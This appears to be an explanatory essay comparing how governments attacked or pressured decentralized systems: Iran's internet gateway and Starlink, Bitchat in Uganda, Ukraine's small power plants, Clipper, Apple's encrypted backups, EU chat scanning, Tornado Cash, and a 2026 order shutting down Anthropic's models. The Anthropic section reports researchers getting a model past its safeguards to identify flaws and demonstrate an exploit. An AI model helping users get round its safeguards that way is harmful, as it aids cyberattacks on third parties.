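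The main way around the gateway was Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. A small dish exchanges radio signals with satellites about 550 km up, which pass the data to the rest of the internet without using Iranian cables. Lawfare reports that digital activists estimated Iran had about 50,000 of these dishes, or roughly one for every 1,800 people, though neighbors can share a connection.

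The government attacked the signal, the equipment and the users. It jammed Starlink's radio frequencies and broadcast false GPS signals, because a terminal needs its location to aim its beam at a satellite. Euronews (2026) cites a Filter.Watch finding that users in parts of Tehran lost up to 40% of their data packets, and Tech Policy Press gives a range of 30–80% for the GPS interference. Jamming therefore disrupted live video much more than short messages. If 40% of packets are lost at random, a text that fits in one packet takes fewer than two tries on average, but a video call keeps breaking up.

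Officials also located terminals with drones and confiscated them. Owning one was punishable by six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten by up to ten years. The risk raised black-market prices, and people in Iran told DW that kits that once sold for around $1,000 later cost more than $5,000. Starlink did get information out of the country, but few ordinary Iranians could afford a terminal or accept the danger of having one.

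Iran justified an earlier shutdown, in June 2025, as protection against Israeli cyberattacks. The threat was real, but it does not explain why the government cut landline calls during protests.

A shutdown also costs a government money, because people need the internet to do their jobs. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that in 2022 the authorities cut mobile networks at night but left fixed lines on, partly to limit the economic damage. This is a small example of labor leverage, which may be weakening. Filter.Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes a move toward giving only approved users access to the global internet, which lets a government keep banks and exporters online while cutting off everyone else. If AI did most of the work in those companies, the government might need to approve very few people.

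### Messages that hop between phones

A mesh network works without the gateway or the satellite. Bitchat, which Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey launched in July 2025, needs no phone network because it sends encrypted messages by Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to headphones. Each phone that receives a message passes it on to others within about 30 meters until it reaches the recipient. The phones that relay a private message can't read it.

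People in Nepal and Indonesia used Bitchat during protests in 2025, but Uganda's internet shutdown was a clearer test of it. The government shut down the internet from January 13 to 18, 2026, around the presidential election on January 15. WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X stayed blocked after the connection returned, according to OONI's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026). The regulator said it wanted to prevent misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement to violence. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) argues that the blanket shutdown violated people's rights and threatened the integrity of the election.

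The opposition leader Bobi Wine had urged his supporters to install Bitchat before the blackout. Varghese, Singh and Soni (2026) reported for Reuters that the research firm Apptopia estimated more than 28,000 downloads in Uganda in the first two weeks of the year. The app's developer claimed over 400,000, according to WeeTracker's *Uganda Falls Silent Online, But A New ‘Bluetooth’ Lifeline Rises*. Neither figure measures how many messages people sent or received during the blackout.

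Even 400,000 downloads would be too few to connect a city. A 30-meter range covers about 2,800 square meters. Kampala, the capital, has close to 10,000 people per square kilometer, so about 28 people would be within that area. Uganda has about 46 million people, so 400,000 downloads would amount to about one for every 115 people. At that rate, a user in Kampala would have an average of only about 0.25 other users within range.

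For messages to spread across a large area, each phone needs an average of about 4.5 others in range, assuming the phones are scattered at random. In Kampala, about 16% of the population would need to be running Bitchat. The app also limits a message to seven hops, or about 200 meters, although a phone can store messages and deliver them later as its owner moves.

Mesh messaging works much better in a crowd. At a rally with one person per square meter, about 2,800 people are within Bluetooth range. If one in 115 of them were users, there would be about 25, enough for messages to spread easily. With only 28,000 users in the country, there would be fewer than two. Bodies and walls absorb Bluetooth signals, so the actual number of users in range would be lower in both cases. Mesh messaging could therefore help people who have already gathered warn one another about the police, but it is a poor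 way to tell people across a city where to gather.

Uganda's regulator warned that it could block Bitchat, Jack Dorsey's Bluetooth messaging app, but blocking it would be difficult once people had installed it. Police could still jam Bluetooth around a square or search people's phones for the app, and an informer could join the mesh network. Soon after Bitchat launched, a security researcher showed that an attacker could impersonate a user's trusted contact, and Dorsey added a warning that outside experts had not yet reviewed the app's security.

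Starlink was not an alternative in Uganda because its service there was suspended for lack of a license, Gizmodo reports. Because the company complied, Uganda's government could block Starlink across the whole country without the terminal-by-terminal search that the Iranian government had to conduct.

### Ukraine's scattered power plants

When the war began, Ukraine's grid depended on a few large plants, which Russia has attacked for years. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine promised 4 gigawatts of new power* cites the energy minister's count of 612 attacks on the energy system in 2025. Winter demand peaks at about 20 gigawatts, but Ukraine's plants and imports could supply only about 13.

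Ukraine has responded by building hundreds of small gas-fired plants. Suppose a region gets 300 megawatts (MW) of power. One accurate missile can black out the region if all the power comes from one large plant, but removes less than 2% of it if the supply is split among 60 plants of 5 MW each. A 5 MW plant costs several million dollars and a long-range drone costs tens of thousands, so the attacker still has the cost advantage in any single exchange. The defender gains because the attacker has to find and hit so many targets.

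By early February 2026 Ukraine had commissioned 1.4 GW of these plants, and private investors had built nearly 60% of it, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026). The ministry's total had reached 1.806 GW by June 18, about 9% of peak winter demand. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s energy campaign failed to break Ukraine* (2026) describes a plan to add 1.5 GW during 2026, of which Ukraine had added roughly 0.6 GW by mid-June.

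Cities that prepared early did better. Zhytomyr had invested in cogeneration, which produces heat and electricity together, and kept its power on. Having equipment was not enough, since emergency boilers elsewhere stayed in storage all winter.

Ukraine had also imported over €2.5 billion worth of batteries by September 2025, according to Green Deal Ukraina. That month the energy company DTEK opened battery sites with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts and 400 megawatt-hours, enough to run at full power for two hours. At peak demand, the whole country would use that much energy in just over a minute. Batteries can't replace power plants, but sites of this size can steady the grid after an attack, and smaller batteries can keep a hospital or a phone tower running.

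Central connections remained just as important. After January 17, Ukraine's electricity imports from the European Union rose from an average of 775 MW to more than 1,700 MW, more than all the small gas plants could produce at the time. The small plants also need gas from pipelines and fields that Russia attacks. Pensioners in high-rise apartments still depend on the city for heat, even when factories can keep working with their own generators.

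### One company's satellites

Ukraine has depended on Starlink for communication since the first days of the full-scale invasion in February 2022. The network is physically very resilient because it has thousands of satellites and soldiers can replace a broken terminal in minutes. But SpaceX owns all of it, so only the hardware is decentralized.

Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered staff to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. On July 24, 2025, a fault in SpaceX's software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the entire front in Ukraine.

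Central control has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government limited Starlink service to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units using smuggled ones. No one could have done this on a network without an owner. The arrangement works well for Ukraine as long as SpaceX agrees with the government's aims, but citizens would be in a much weaker position if SpaceX wanted to please their government.

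### The Clipper chip

Governments usually find it easier to give orders than to jam signals. The United States tried to shape encryption before it became common. On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let police listen with legal authorization. The administration wanted to give businesses and ordinary people strong protection while keeping wiretaps useful against drug traffickers, terrorists and organized crime.

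Every Clipper chip had its own key, which the government split into two halves and gave to two agencies. Each call began with a block of data that identified the key police needed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit code. A random fake would pass about once in 65,536 tries, so a user could find one that worked in under an hour. The call would still be encrypted, but police could not use the block to identify the key.

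Using Clipper was voluntary, few people bought it, and by 1996 the program had effectively ended. The government also investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years over whether the spread of PGP abroad broke export law, and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. People could copy PGP freely during the investigation, so they had an alternative that no manufacturer or agency controlled.

### Britain's demand on Apple

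Most people now get their encryption from large companies, which makes an order to one company far more effective than it was three decades ago. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts iCloud backups end to end. In January 2025 Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, secretly ordered Apple to ensure it could provide access to such data for users anywhere in the world. The order was a technical capability notice. FIPR's *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) points out that companies may not reveal that they have received one. The Washington Post revealed the order on February 7.

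The British government argues that police need such data to catch terrorists and people who sexually abuse children. According to CADE's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data*, officials with a notice still need separate legal authority to open anyone's account. In the government's view, Apple's feature cut off evidence that investigators with a valid warrant used to get, and the order would only restore that access.

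Apple replied to Britain's demand that it had never built a backdoor and never would. The technical objection is strong, because the ability to open any account would be a very valuable target for hackers. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had entered American phone companies' networks, including systems for court-ordered wiretaps. If Apple built the capability for Britain, it would also find it hard to refuse a harsher government.

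Later in February 2025, Apple withdrew the feature from new users in Britain. This kept its encryption intact elsewhere but gave the British government much of what it wanted, because Apple can read ordinary iCloud backups. Users can still make encrypted backups on their own computers, but the experiments on adoption suggest that few will.

The US government objected to the worldwide demand, and by October 2025 the Home Office had issued a new order limited to British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Apple has challenged the narrower demand in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Malwarebytes' *Apple battles it out again with the UK over encrypted iCloud access* (2026) shows that the dispute was still going on in August 2026. The campaign group Privacy International has brought its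 own case contesting the lawfulness and secrecy of such orders.

### Scanning messages in the European Union

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have required messaging services to search users' chats for child sexual abuse material. The case for it is serious because sharing a picture of abuse harms the child again each time, and companies' reports lead police to abusers they would otherwise miss. The US organization that collects these reports received 20.5 million of them in 2024. End-to-end encryption prevents a company from finding such material on its servers.

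An encrypted service could comply with an order to detect illegal pictures only by searching on the user's phone, before encryption. The app would calculate a fingerprint of each picture and compare it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal pictures. The matching can be quite accurate, but the user can't inspect the list, and a later government could add political images to it.

Finding new illegal pictures, or adults who are grooming children, requires AI that makes more mistakes. Suppose a service scans a billion pictures a day, of which 1,000 are illegal. A detector that catches 90% of the illegal ones and wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000 would produce 900 correct reports and about a million false ones. Police would have trouble finding the 900, and strangers would look at many innocent family photographs.

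Governments in the EU's Council could not agree for more than three years. TechRadar's *Chat Control* describes how Denmark broke the deadlock in November 2025 by making scanning voluntary. Negotiations with the European Parliament began on December 9. On March 26, 2026, Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending a temporary law that let companies scan voluntarily, and the law lapsed after April 3, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

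The negotiators met for the fourth time on May 11, and the Council's note on that meeting still lists next steps instead of an agreement. Citizens, cryptographers and companies blocked a mandate for years through ordinary politics, without new technology. They could because the proposal was public, unlike the secret order to Apple.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash has no company in the middle that could comply with an order or leave a market, as Apple could. It is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from. If 100 people each deposit one ether, any of them can later withdraw one to a new address by giving a zero-knowledge proof that she made one of the deposits. An observer sees the withdrawal but can't tell which of the 100 made it. This is useful to someone who doesn't want her employer to see everything she buys or which causes she supports, and equally useful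 to a thief who wants to hide the source of stolen money.

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean state hackers. North Korea uses such money to pay for its weapons programs. The $7 billion was close to the total that had passed through the service, so it included lawful transactions too.

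The program kept running because its developers had given up the ability to change it. But its website went down, GitHub removed the code, and the company behind a major digital dollar froze funds at the listed addresses. By November 2022, almost 80% of new Ethereum blocks came through intermediaries that refused the sanctioned payments, though those payments still went through, usually within about a minute. Far fewer people used the service, however, which made it less private because each depositor had fewer others to hide among.

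In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because nobody owned the parts of the program that could not be changed. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. By then prosecutors had charged the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in May 2024, and an American jury convicted Roman Storm on August 6, 2025, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

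The jury could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and to violate sanctions (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) gives April 26, 2027 as the date for a second trial, at which Storm could face up to 40 years. Prosecutors argued that Storm profited from a service he knew criminals were using. Storm argued that he couldn't control what strangers did with the software. The cypherpunks expected code to be beyond the reach of governments. Tornado Cash's code was, but the government could still prosecute the people who wrote it, and other programmers may decide that privacy tools aren't worth the risk.

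### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

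The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could do the same. Outsiders can't compare Anthropic's account with the government's because the government published neither the order nor its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the order was probably based on a 2018 export control law that lets officials send companies private notices. It calls the breadth of this notice unprecedented.

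Users had no warning, no explanation and nobody to appeal to, so the merits of the case made little difference to them. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. The damage was limited because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. Users also kept any open-weight model they had downloaded.

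The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Both models returned on July 1. Fable now had a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the company had strong reasons to cooperate because it relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

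Opening an account with a second American company would have protected users only partly, because on June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch about two weeks later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law from Congress. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but warns that a president could secretly give one political party access before an election and deny it to the other.

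There is no evidence that this has happened. But the public could not easily find out, because the administration has not published its rules. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the rules cover and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

### Where each system can be stopped

| System | Main point of attack | What survived |
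|---|---|---|
| Iran's internet | One state gateway | Almost nothing |
| Starlink in Iran | Radio signals, terminals and users | Some connections, at high risk |
| Starlink in Uganda | The company | Nothing legal |
| Bitchat in Uganda | App stores, or users' phones | Messages over short distances |
| Small plants in Ukraine | Each plant, or the gas supply | Most plants after any one attack |
| Encrypted iCloud backups in Britain | The company | The feature for some existing users, for a time |
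| Tornado Cash | Websites and developers | The program, with fewer users |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The company | Older and rival models |

Companies were the easiest targets for governments. Anthropic complied within hours, and Apple withdrew its feature in Britain within weeks, because each had staff, offices and revenue that a government could threaten. Nearly everyone depends on these companies because their tools are much easier to use than the alternatives. Citizens get some protection when a company can sue, as Apple did, or when other countries where it has customers object.

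Attacks on hardware and users took far more effort. Iran needed jammers, drones and prison sentences to suppress a network that Uganda's government could keep out by withholding a license. Citizens are better protected when repression takes more effort, but how much better depends on how many people a ruler is willing to punish and how many officers he has to do it. Drones that search rooftops automatically would reduce the number of officers he needs.

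Governments can punish developers even when they can't stop the program. This works slowly, as with Tornado Cash, whose code outlasted the sanctions, but it discourages people from fixing flaws or writing the next version. A program will gradually become less secure if nobody can maintain it without risking punishment.

App stores could become the simplest way to block a tool like Bitchat before people need it. Apple removed many VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017 to comply with local law, and most iPhone owners cannot easily install apps from anywhere else. Android users can copy an app from a friend's phone, even during a blackout. But Google announced in 2025 that most Android phones would stop installing apps from developers who had not verified their identity. It later promised a way around this for experienced users.
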